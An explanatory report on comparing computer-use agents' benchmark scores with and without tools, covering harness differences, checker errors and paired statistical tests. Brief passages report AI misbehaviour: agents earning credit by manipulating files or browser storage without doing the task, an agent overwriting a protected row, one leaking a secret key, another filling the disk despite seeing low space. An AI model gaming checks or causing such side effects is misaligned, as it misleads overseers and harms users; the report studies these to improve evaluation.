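Suppose that tools raise an agent's success from 50% to 60% on the old tasks and from 45% to 48% on the new ones. Success without tools fell from 50% to 45%, so the new tasks are somewhat harder. The gain from tools also fell, from 10 points to 3, so about 7 of the original 10 points depended on how well the tools matched the old tasks. If the gain had stayed near 10 points, the tools would be about as useful on requests their developers had not seen. Reviewers could record which new tasks have a suitable tool, to show whether a smaller gain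 came from missing tools or from tools that work less well on unfamiliar files.

None of these studies ran this test in full. The study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest with its original commands, because the method used to produce them starts from an application rather than a list of test tasks. The 37.6% coverage gives some indication of how much a general-purpose tool set can miss on tasks from another source. But the study did not test GPT-5.5 with the screen alone, or any agent with both the screen and the commands, so it gives no estimate of what such tools add.

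Shi and colleagues tested whether a model can use tools it has not seen before. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a mix of clicking and commands, then gave it OSWorld-MCP's tools, which had not appeared in training. It scored 28.7% on 244 tasks, compared with 20.9% for the same model with the tools but without this training. This is evidence that skill in using tools carries over to a new tool set. The test doesn't show whether the tools would help with other tasks, because Jia and colleagues built them for these ones.

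### The same tools, listed differently

An agent's score also depends on which of the available tools the harness shows it and in what order. In the preprint's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in the previous section, success was 15.5% with all 158 tools listed, 20.5% with the list filtered by application, and 22.7% with the filtered list shuffled. That range is larger than most of the gains the stronger agents in that study got from having tools. The range is uncertain because Jia and colleagues' repository gives a revised score only for the filtered, unshuffled list.

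Filtering shortens the list from 158 tools to the 15 that an agent needs when working in LibreOffice's document program. With the full list, Gemini's successes that included a tool call fell from about 51 to 31 of the 250 marked tasks, while its successes without one rose from about 11 to 14.

With the full list, Gemini's runs also fell from an average of 11.4 steps to 8.8. On the 111 tasks without a labour-saving tool, the average fell from 13.9 steps to 9.2 and success stayed at 9.9%. The model may have given up or declared the task finished too early, rather than become more efficient. Jia and colleagues don't discuss the shorter runs.

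How tools are filtered also matters. Xu and colleagues ran four models on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark with no screen, and changed only how their system selected which of the same 527 tools to show for each task. Success was 12 to 38 points higher with their own method than with an existing one. However, these tasks are less like computer use, and an AI model judged the results instead of a final-state checker.

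Selection also depends on the tools' descriptions. When Xu and colleagues swapped descriptions among 30% of their OSWorld tools, the average overlap between the ten tools selected before and after was only 0.58, where 1 means identical lists. They did not run any tasks with the swapped descriptions, so the effect on success is unknown.

A tool that the harness selects may not work on the day of the test. One web search tool in LiveMCPBench failed on all 38 of its calls because of the search service's rate limits. The tool ranked near the top for a request about the latest AI news before Xu and colleagues' system learned to rank it lower.

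## Why are published scores with and without tools hard to compare?

Most published scores don't come from experiments that change only the tools. In August 2026, the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can act through code, led the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 came next with 86.0% and had no separate way to run code. These scores don't show how much of the 4.2-point difference comes from code, because the two entries may differ in the model as well as in the harness. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard doesn't name the model inside the Intelligence-Indeed Agent.

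### What the leaderboard records

Xie and colleagues sort the entries into three types. A general model, such as Claude, can do many things besides operating a computer. A specialized model is trained specifically for computer use. An agentic framework runs one or more models in a structured workflow, often with one planning and another finding the coordinates to click.

The other columns describe the set-up, but each leaves something open:

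| Column | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Whether the agent also receives a text description of the screen | How much of the tree it receives |
| Coding action | Whether the agent has a separate way to run code | What the code may do, and how often the agent uses it |
| Multi-rollout | Whether the agent makes several attempts at a task and submits one | How it picks the attempt |
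| Max steps | The step budget | How much an agent can do in one step |
| Runs and standard deviation | How many times the benchmark was repeated, and how much the results varied | How much the results would vary for agents with a single run |

Most entries have a single run, and their standard deviation appears as 0.0. That only means there was no second result to compare with.

A "No" under coding action doesn't rule out shell commands, because an agent can still type them into a terminal window. There is also no column for application tools such as those in OSWorld-MCP.

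Access to code usually comes with a framework. Of the 26 leaderboard entries with a coding action, 21 are agentic frameworks. No agent appears both with and without a coding action, so no two entries differ only in access to code. The closest pairs use the same model inside different software.

### One model in several frameworks

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside a framework called Pointer Agent, both with a 100-step limit. Pointer Agent added code, but also whatever prompts, planning and checking its developers had built around the model.

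Changes to a harness can affect scores a lot. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic later reported 78.5% for Sonnet 4.6 in a revised version of its own harness, also with 100 steps, which is 6.4 points above the official result and only 3 points below Pointer Agent. Steel.dev notes that the revised harness had a repaired zoom tool and allowed 128,000 tokens per turn, but doesn't say whether the model could run code. A zoom tool helps a model see the screen, but the leaderboard has no column that would show whether a model had one.

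The results for OpenAI's o3 make it even harder to credit code:

| Agent | Coding action | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | No | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Jedi-7B with o3 | No | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Agent-S2.5 with o3 | No | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| GTA1 with o3 | Yes | not listed | 48.6% | 53.1% |

Agent-S2.5 scored 33 points higher than o3 without a coding action, so the 30-point difference between the first and last rows is not evidence that code added 30 points. Agent-S2.5 and GTA1 both use a second model to find coordinates, which could explain most of the improvement.

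Scores also vary widely among frameworks with code. With Claude Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, three of them scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3%, while UiPath's Screen Agent scored 67.1% without a coding action. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's figure for the model alone as 66.3%. Code therefore seems to add between zero and ten points, depending on the framework.

Taking the score with tools from one publication and the score without them from another is just as risky. Jia and colleagues found that tools raised Agent-S2.5's score in their own harness, to 49.5%. But the agent's official score without tools, at 50 steps, is 54.2%, so comparing those two figures suggests that tools lowered the score by 4.7 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's apparent loss in the ToolCUA paper arose in a similar way.

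Other sites also get some details wrong when they copy the results. Steel.dev lists UiPath's agent at 53.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, but in Yutori's copy of the official results, the agent got that score with GPT-5 and 50 steps.

### Steps, attempts and task versions

The step budget can change a score as much as the framework does. CoAct-1 can write scripts, and its score rose from 39.8% with 15 steps to 60.8% with 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with 50 steps (35.8%) as with 100 (35.6%).

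Equal step budgets don't guarantee equal amounts of work either. GBOX, an agent with no coding action, scored 64.2% with 15 steps, more than CoAct-1 scored with 150. The difference could come from a better model or from doing more work in each step, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

Agents can also score higher by making several attempts at a task and choosing among them. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% when it chose among ten. Both versions had a coding action, so anyone comparing the ten-attempt version with a GUI-only agent that made one attempt would attribute to code about 7 points that came from the extra attempts.

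The set of tasks also varies, because researchers may leave out the eight Google Drive tasks. An agent that passes 325 of the other 361 tasks scores 90.0%, but 88.1% if it attempts those eight and fails them all. Xie and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which set they used.

Changes to the tasks can especially affect agents with tools. In the 2025 revision, XLANG Lab added conditions such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions, which may forbid a script that was acceptable before. In other tasks, the checker began to accept solutions it had rejected before. An old score with scripts and a new score without them would therefore be based on different criteria for success.

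XLANG Lab also found that results depended on the speed of the computer. Some research groups altered the tasks to get higher scores, which made published results "increasingly opaque and incomparable". The official leaderboard reduces these problems because most agents run on the same kind of machine, although trusted institutions may submit their own recordings. Agents still differ in their prompts, planning and tools.

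### When the developer changes its harness

AI companies usually publish their own scores when they release a model, often with only a short note on the setup. Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified in Anthropic's revised harness, compared with an earlier figure of 79.6%.

That is about as large as the gap between some competitors. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) published a table with Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, each taken from its developer's own publications. The table refers readers to a note about harness changes, but a reader who looks only at the scores sees a 6.3-point lead. It is unknown how much of that lead would remain if both models were tested in the same harness.

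Anthropic's note for Fable 5 is more detailed than most. It reports an average over five runs of 361 tasks, with a limit of 100 steps and the highest effort setting. The official result, from a single run, was one point higher than that average. But Steel.dev could not confirm that the complete harness is public. Without the code, outsiders can't check which actions the model could take or repeat the run without one of them.

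Moonshot AI states directly in a brief note whether Kimi K2.5 used tools. Steel.dev summarizes the note as "GUI-only actions without external tools". The company's score of 63.3% matches the official one.

Comparison tables in developers' own documents, like those in the press, can mix scores from different harnesses. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, scores for other companies' models are "generally drawn from those developers' published results or public leaderboards". Anthropic ran some of the tests itself, but where it didn't, the harness changes along with the model.

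### The tool setting in OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the original benchmark. To submit a reimbursement claim in one task, the agent must follow a PDF guide, match receipts with emails and bank records, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score also gives credit for unfinished work, based on each task's checkpoints, which average about 27 per task.

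The leaderboard's tool-setting column shows whether the model sends one tool call per step ("single", also labelled "standard") or can send several before it sees the next screenshot ("batched"). In this benchmark, a "tool call" can be any action the model sends, including a click. The column doesn't record whether the agent had application tools or a shell.

Two models ran in both settings, with a budget of 500 steps:

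| Model | Setting | Binary score | Partial score | Steps per task | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 481.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | 597.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95.2 | 149.8 |

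Batching, which means sending actions in groups, raised the binary score by 2.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.3 points for Opus 4.7, or about two and five tasks respectively. It raised the partial score only for Opus 4.8. These are the cleanest comparisons on the leaderboard, but they don't measure the effect of access to tools.

Scores can be hard to compare even when the step budget is the same, because one step can include several calls. Opus 4.8 averaged 4.7 calls per step when it could batch them, so it could do much more in the same 500 steps.

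The step budget can also change how models compare. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 in partial score by 46.7% to 20.3% with 150 steps, but only by 49.5% to 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5 always batches its calls, while this Opus 4.7 entry used single calls, so much of the gap at 150 steps may reflect how much each model could do in each step.

### How much of this is clicking?

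Agents on OSWorld 2.0 use the command line heavily, whatever their tool setting. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that clicks made up 27.4% of all actions and terminal commands 24.7%. The models worked from screenshots, and the paper's set-up description mentions no separate shell tool. The models presumably typed the commands into a terminal window or ran them through the Python code that some models use to control the mouse and keyboard.

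Models also differ in how much they rely on such methods. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, application interfaces and direct work with files. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these methods and about the same share on the GUI. These figures come from one run per model, so they only roughly describe how each model works. But they still show that a score on this benchmark doesn't isolate skill at using the GUI, even when no tools have been added.

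### One model, two sets of scores

A newer list of results is available on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, from a company that helped to develop the benchmark. In early December 2026, it included these results for 500 steps:

| Model | Effort level | Setting | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum | Batched | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Maximum | Batched | 39.3% | 69.6% |
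| Claude Opus 5 | Maximum | Batched | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | Batched | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Adaptive | Batched | 26.9% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Maximum | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Maximum | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Maximum | Single | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The best batched result is more than twice the best single result, but the newest models appear only in the batched setting, so comparing the two groups would mostly compare newer models with older ones.

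Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at each of its five effort levels, with identical labels but different scores, and doesn't explain why. At the maximum level, the two binary scores are almost 13 points apart. The benchmark has had two releases, on 24 June and 8 August, with different tasks and grading, so the two scores in each pair may come from different releases.

This difference also affects the 3.8-point gain that Wang and colleagues reported for Opus 5 with their tools, because they used the lower entry as the baseline. Against the higher entry, the same result would be a 9.1-point loss. That comparison would be unfair if the higher score comes from a different release, but readers couldn't tell this from the label.

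A chart may not show which tool and reasoning settings produced a score. Epoch AI, for example, plots the binary scores from the public leaderboard at 500 steps but keeps those settings in a separate data file.

### What developers report for OSWorld 2.0

The developers' own scores are harder still to compare, because they use different parts of the benchmark and combine runs in different ways. The table gives partial scores, with the configuration as Steel.dev summarizes it:

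| Model | Developer | Partial score | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | August release, 500 steps, modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | August release, offline subset, highest score at any effort level |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | 500 steps, average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, 500 steps, best of three runs, batched calls |
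| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | August release, maximum effort, Meta's own GUI harness |

Google's best of three runs tends to be higher than Anthropic's average of five, even if the models are equally good. If the results of repeated runs are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, this would add 1.7 points, more than the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5 in the table.

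OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement defines the offline subset in a footnote as the tasks that work without internet access. According to the same footnote, the Claude scores come from runs under the benchmark's official settings, whereas Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. This is presumably why the announcement has no score for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark. The announcement's 70.2% score for Opus 5 comes from a run by the benchmark's developers.

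The same results table specifies "no tools" for ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, and "w/ tools" for the exam Humanity's Last Exam. For OSWorld 2.0, neither the table nor the footnote specifies which tools GPT-6 Astra had or how many steps it could take. OpenAI reports that the model needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times are useful for comparing speed, but readers still need a description of the actions available to the model.

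Google's note lists the company's own harness, batched calls and compaction (condensing earlier work so the model can continue a long task). Meta describes a harness for controlling a full Ubuntu desktop through the GUI. Neither summary specifies whether the model used a terminal. In Yutori's September 2026 table, nine of the 22 results with 500 steps, including the top five, have no entry for the tool setting.

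Independent runs can differ from the developers' figures. Meta reported a binary score of 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, while Snorkel AI lists 39.3%. The ranking also depends on whether one compares binary or partial scores. Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score (73.0%) than Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's lower-scoring run (68.3%), but a lower binary score (28.3% to 31.4%).

The grader can also change along with the tools. In OSWorld 2.0, an AI model judges checkpoints worth 11.5% of the total score, and an AI model also plays the user who answers the agent's questions. The benchmark's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can run shell commands as well as click, and uses Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the grader and the simulated user.

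Changing the grader can move the partial score by at most 11.5 points, and probably by much less. The binary score is more sensitive to the grader, because a single different judgment can turn a completed task into a failure. Changing the simulated user can alter the run itself, since the new user may give the agent a better or worse answer.

### When the checker rejects a correct result

A comparison can mislead even if both agents run in the same harness, because a checker may treat their solutions differently. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 of the others.

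Of the 150 runs, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified. In eight of these, the checker rejected a valid solution. In another two, the task itself was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. These ten runs make up 17.5% of the OSWorld failures, though with so few runs the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 29%.

The judgments were also difficult. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer. The estimate is therefore good evidence that such errors are fairly common, but it is too imprecise to use for correcting a score.

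These errors matter when agents use tools because whoever writes a checker usually has a particular solution in mind, and a script may reach the goal in a form they didn't expect. XLANG Lab found checkers that rejected spreadsheet formulas equivalent to the expected one, and it had to improve how other checkers compared formulas with typed values. The FreeCAD task that an agent failed because of an internal name is another example.

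Suppose one agent works by clicking, another uses tools, and each does 70% of the tasks correctly. If the checkers reject 3% of the first agent's correct results and 8% of the second's, the measured scores are 67.9% and 64.4%. Tools would then appear to lower the score by 3.5 points, although the agents are equally good. These rejection rates are invented, because Dong and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two kinds of solution.

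Some failures by agents that avoid the screen are real mistakes rather than checker errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a workbook. It edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

Checkers can also be too lenient. OSWorld 2.0 looked for ways to earn credit by manipulating files, application interfaces or browser storage without doing what the user asked. Agents with tools have more opportunities to earn credit this way. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often agents pass without doing the task, or whether checker errors favor clicking or tools overall.

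## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Even with the same harness and error-free checkers, a gain of 3 percentage points on OSWorld can easily be due to chance. An agent that passes a task in one run may fail it in the next, and another set of equally suitable tasks would have produced a different score. Researchers can estimate both kinds of variation, but usually need more than the two success rates.

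### When only the two totals are known

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error then estimates how far a score typically falls from the agent's success rate on the whole pool. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, each attempted once, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A success rate of 43% on 361 tasks has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 38% to 48%.

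The difference between two independent scores is noisier than either score. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 3.7 points here, so the 95% interval for a 3-point gain runs from about −4 to 10. The OSWorld-MCP preprint reports a gain of about 3 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 40.1% to 43.3%. Those scores are averages of three runs, so 3.7 points somewhat overstates the noise, but the preprint reports no error bars.

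Smaller benchmarks are even less precise. A single score of 20% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 has a standard error of 3.8 points.

### Counting the tasks that changed

The two scores aren't really independent, because the agent attempts the same tasks in both settings, and a task that is easy without tools is usually easy with them. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the two results on each task. Suppose the agent passes *b* tasks only with tools and *c* tasks only without them. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

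SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here are two invented results with the same totals, in which an agent passes 144 of 361 tasks without tools and 156 with them:

| | Tools fix 40 tasks and break 28 | Tools fix 14 tasks and break 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Standard error | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 95% interval | −1.1 to 7.8 points | 1.2 to 5.5 points |
| McNemar's χ² | 2.1 | 9.0 |
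| p-value | 0.15 | 0.003 |

The same net gain of 12 tasks is compatible with no effect when 68 tasks changed outcome, but is good evidence of an effect when only 16 did. A reader who sees only the success rates, 39.9% and 43.2%, can't tell which happened.

McNemar's test, in the last two rows, rests on the idea that if tools made no difference, a changed task would be equally likely to change in either direction. Its formula is

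χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, so chance alone would produce such a large imbalance less than 5% of the time. A net gain of 12 tasks exceeds 3.84 only if at most 36 tasks changed, for example 24 fixed and 12 broken. When few tasks changed, an exact calculation, like the one used for coin tosses, is safer. For 14 fixed and 2 broken, it gives a p-value of 0.004.

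Papers rarely publish *b* and *c*, but readers who have only the totals can use the standard error of a single score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question and found that the two were usually close with one attempt per question. For scores around 43% on 361 tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a gain has to exceed about 5 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise.

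Wang's examples come mainly from coding and mathematics, so the rule is only a rough guide for computer use. By this rule, Claude 4 Sonnet's revised gain of 6.1 points is probably more than chance, while Agent-S2.5's 2.4 points could well be chance. Averaging three runs, as Jia and colleagues did, lowers the threshold somewhat.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Computer-use agents are quite inconsistent from run to run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated runs of the same agents on OSWorld. Agent S3 with GPT-5 passed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It passed the remaining tasks, about 42% of the total, on some attempts and failed them on others, so the result of a single run on those tasks depended partly on luck.

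They also ran other models three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 70.2% of the tasks per run and passed 61.2% in all three runs. Kimi K2.5 passed 50.8% on average and 35.7% in all three. These results imply that two runs of Sonnet 4.6 with the same setup would give different results on roughly 30 to 65 of the 361 tasks, and two runs of Kimi K2.5 on roughly 55 to 110.

An agent's results could differ on 68 tasks, as in the invented example above, between two runs without tools. Only an unusually consistent agent's results would differ on just 16, so a comparison with one run in each setting will seldom be as clear as the invented 14-and-2 example.

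Many of these changes cancel out in the total score. The same results imply that its standard deviation between runs is about 1.1 to 1.6 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 1.4 to 2.0 points for Kimi K2.5.

Coding agents vary by similar amounts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each configuration ten times on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

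Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero didn't remove the variation, and one agent still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also removed this randomness and found that agents on OSWorld still passed a task in one run and failed it in another. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it also changes how the model behaves.

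Cosmetic changes to the desktop can also change scores. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made such changes, Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 70.2% to 67.5%. This 2.7-point drop is about as large as many of the gains researchers attribute to tools.

Rankings can also reverse when runs are repeated. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests how many planted defects GUI agents find in applications. An agent using a DeepSeek model beat one using GLM in a single run, but over four runs GLM averaged 24.7% and DeepSeek 21.1%. Each had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs, so even the four-run ranking is uncertain.

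### What repeated runs can and can't settle

Repeating the runs reduces the luck in individual attempts but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Miller's formula for a paired difference separates the two:

SE² = (*ω*² + (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)/*K*)/*n*

*K* is the number of runs in each setting. The two *σ*² terms, one with tools and one without, measure how much results vary when the agent repeats the same task. *ω*² measures how much the true effect of tools varies from task to task. Adding tasks shrinks all three terms, but adding runs shrinks only the *σ*² terms.

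For example, suppose tools turn certain failure into certain success on 8% of tasks and do the reverse on 5%, for a true gain of 3 points, and that both *σ*² terms are 0.07, which is within the range for Sonnet 4.6. On 361 tasks, the standard error is 2.7 points with one run per setting and 2.1 with five, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.9. A measured gain of 3 points would therefore not be clearly different from zero, however many runs there were.

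But that applies to claims about the wider pool of tasks. If the claim concerns only these 361 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and five runs give a standard error of 0.9 points, so the same 3-point gain is quite clear.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST recommends stating which one a result describes.

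Fan and colleagues' standard errors seem to reflect variation between runs, so their gain of 4.0 points and loss of 5.9 are well supported for the 309 tasks they used but less certain for other tasks.

Detecting a small improvement takes many runs, even on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent must be run 2 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement, 9 times for a 2-point improvement, and 36 times for a 1-point improvement.

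Five runs of 309 tasks produce 1,545 attempts, but treating these as 1,545 independent tasks makes the standard error too small. Miller averages the attempts at each task before calculating the standard error.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. OSWorld tasks that share an application may be related in this way, since one faulty spreadsheet tool could affect dozens of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

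Sources disagree about whether one run per setting can ever be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a small p-value can't make a comparison of single runs reliable, because two runs reveal little about how much each method's results vary. Wang's analysis is less strict, because if an agent attempts each task independently, the variation across hundreds of tasks already includes the randomness in each attempt. The objection to single runs is stronger when something affects a whole run, such as a slow server or a search service outage.

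### Do tools help one model more than another?

Suppose tools raise one model's success by 5 points and another's by 2, each with a standard error of 2 points. Only the 5-point gain is statistically significant, but these results are little evidence that tools help the first model more. The gains differ by 3 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to 8.5 points.

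To claim that tools help one model more than another, researchers need to test the difference between the two models' gains from tools. If both models attempted the same tasks, researchers can calculate this difference for each task and compute the standard error from those values. That standard error accounts for any tendency for tools to help both models on the same tasks.

The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that Fan and colleagues tested probably pass. Their changes with tools differ by 9.9 points. Each change was larger than two of its standard errors, so those standard errors are below 2.0 and 2.95 points. The standard error of the difference is then below about 3.6 points, which makes the difference at least 2.7 standard errors. This is good evidence that tools affected the two versions differently on these tasks.

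Such tests need a lot of data. Fan and colleagues ran one on only 13 tasks, after training their agent to work with fewer screenshots. Before the training, they set a threshold that success with fewer screenshots should improve by at least 15 points more than success with the usual number. The largest difference was 12.8 points, and later ones were 7.7 to 9.0, with a margin of about 11 points either way. They recorded the test as failed and didn't lower the threshold.

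### Picking the best of several tool configurations

A developer can try ten versions of a tool list, run each one once and publish the best score. If all ten are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, that score will be on average 2.3 points above the true success rate. If the developer runs the GUI-only agent just once, tools will seem to help even when they do nothing.

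Real configurations can differ by more than this. In the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier, scores with three versions of the tool list ranged from 15.5% to 22.7%. The usual configuration gave a gain of 13.1 points over the GUI-only score, and the best would have given 15.3. Jia and colleagues published all three scores and kept the usual configuration.

Choosing the best run introduces the same bias. With tools, Fan and colleagues' reasoning model averaged 34.5%, but its best run reached 37.9%. Comparing that run with the GUI-only average would have shown a gain of 7.4 points instead of 4.0.

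Rerunning the winning configuration removes the advantage of a lucky run, but not the advantage of a tool list that happens to suit these particular tasks. To remove both, the developer has to choose the configuration on some tasks and measure the gain on others. Measuring on fewer tasks is less precise. A score of 43% on half of OSWorld's tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points.

Trying many configurations also makes p-values misleading. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect in any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison made, including any the user might prefer to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's, requires the smallest of ten p-values to be below 0.005. The 14-and-2 result would pass if it were the best of ten comparisons, but not if it were the best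 of twenty, where the limit is 0.0025.

Researchers can also test all the configurations together before choosing the best one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to more than two models that answer the same questions, and the method also works for comparing several tool lists.

Trying several configurations is still reasonable, since a poor prompt or tool list can hide what an agent is able to do. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance warns that such tuning can overfit, and asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then see how many configurations the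 published one was chosen from. The guidance doesn't formally cover agents, though it notes that its practices apply to many agent evaluations.

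## What should a report of results with and without tools contain?

Whether a score should include tools depends on what the score is for. A company whose accounting program has no API needs to know how well an agent works through the screen. A government body assessing misuse needs to know the most an agent can do with the best tools anyone might give it. A customer choosing between two products needs results for each product as sold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide on a test's purpose before running it and to state that purpose in their report.

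### Which setting suits which purpose?

The GUI-only setting is suitable for testing how well an agent operates a screen, provided the tasks need the screen. Brand and Burnham estimated that almost half of OSWorld's tasks require little or no use of the graphical interface. OSWorld's overall score therefore partly measures scripting, even if the harness accepts no tool calls. A separate score for the tasks that do rely on the interface would measure screen skill better.

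To judge risk, evaluators need results from the hybrid setting with a strong set of tools. A low GUI-only score could be falsely reassuring, because an agent that clicks badly may still succeed with a script. Each model should also get the prompts and harness that suit it. The International Network wants identical grading for every model, but accepts different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Even a score from a carefully tuned setup is only a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone else may build better tools.

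Tuning reduces the number of tasks left for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of a benchmark and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. On OSWorld's 361 tasks, that leaves 72 to 108, and a score near 43% would have a standard error of about 5 to 6 points. Such a score is far too imprecise to measure a 3-point gain from tools, but risk assessors often need to answer a coarser question, such as whether an agent can do a kind of task at all.

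A benchmark score also can't measure how much an agent would help a person with harmful plans. Uplift studies address this by comparing what people can do with and without AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

A product test should use the tools, permissions and safeguards that customers get. Success rate alone doesn't describe a product well, because reliability and harmful side effects also matter. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on an earlier NIST draft, called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asked for reliability to be an objective too. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent could upload a software project as asked but leak a secret key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled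 the disk.

Measuring what the tools add requires two scores, one with the tools and one without, from the same agent in the same harness on the same tasks, so none of these scores is enough by itself.

### A minimum and a fuller standard

Readers need the minimum in this table to interpret a comparison. The fuller standard would also let them check the comparison and find out why the scores differ.

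| Item | Minimum | Fuller standard |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the score is for | An analysis plan written before the runs |
| Settings | GUI-only and hybrid, with the same model, harness, tasks and limits | Tools-only, and a run with tool descriptions but no working tools |
| Permitted actions | What the agent may do in each setting, and how the harness enforces this | The number of runs in which the agent broke the rules |
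| Tools | The full list, its origin, and whether its makers had seen the test tasks | Results on new tasks by authors who haven't seen the tools |
| Tool use | The share of tasks with a suitable tool, and the share on which the agent called one | Whether the calls had the intended effect |
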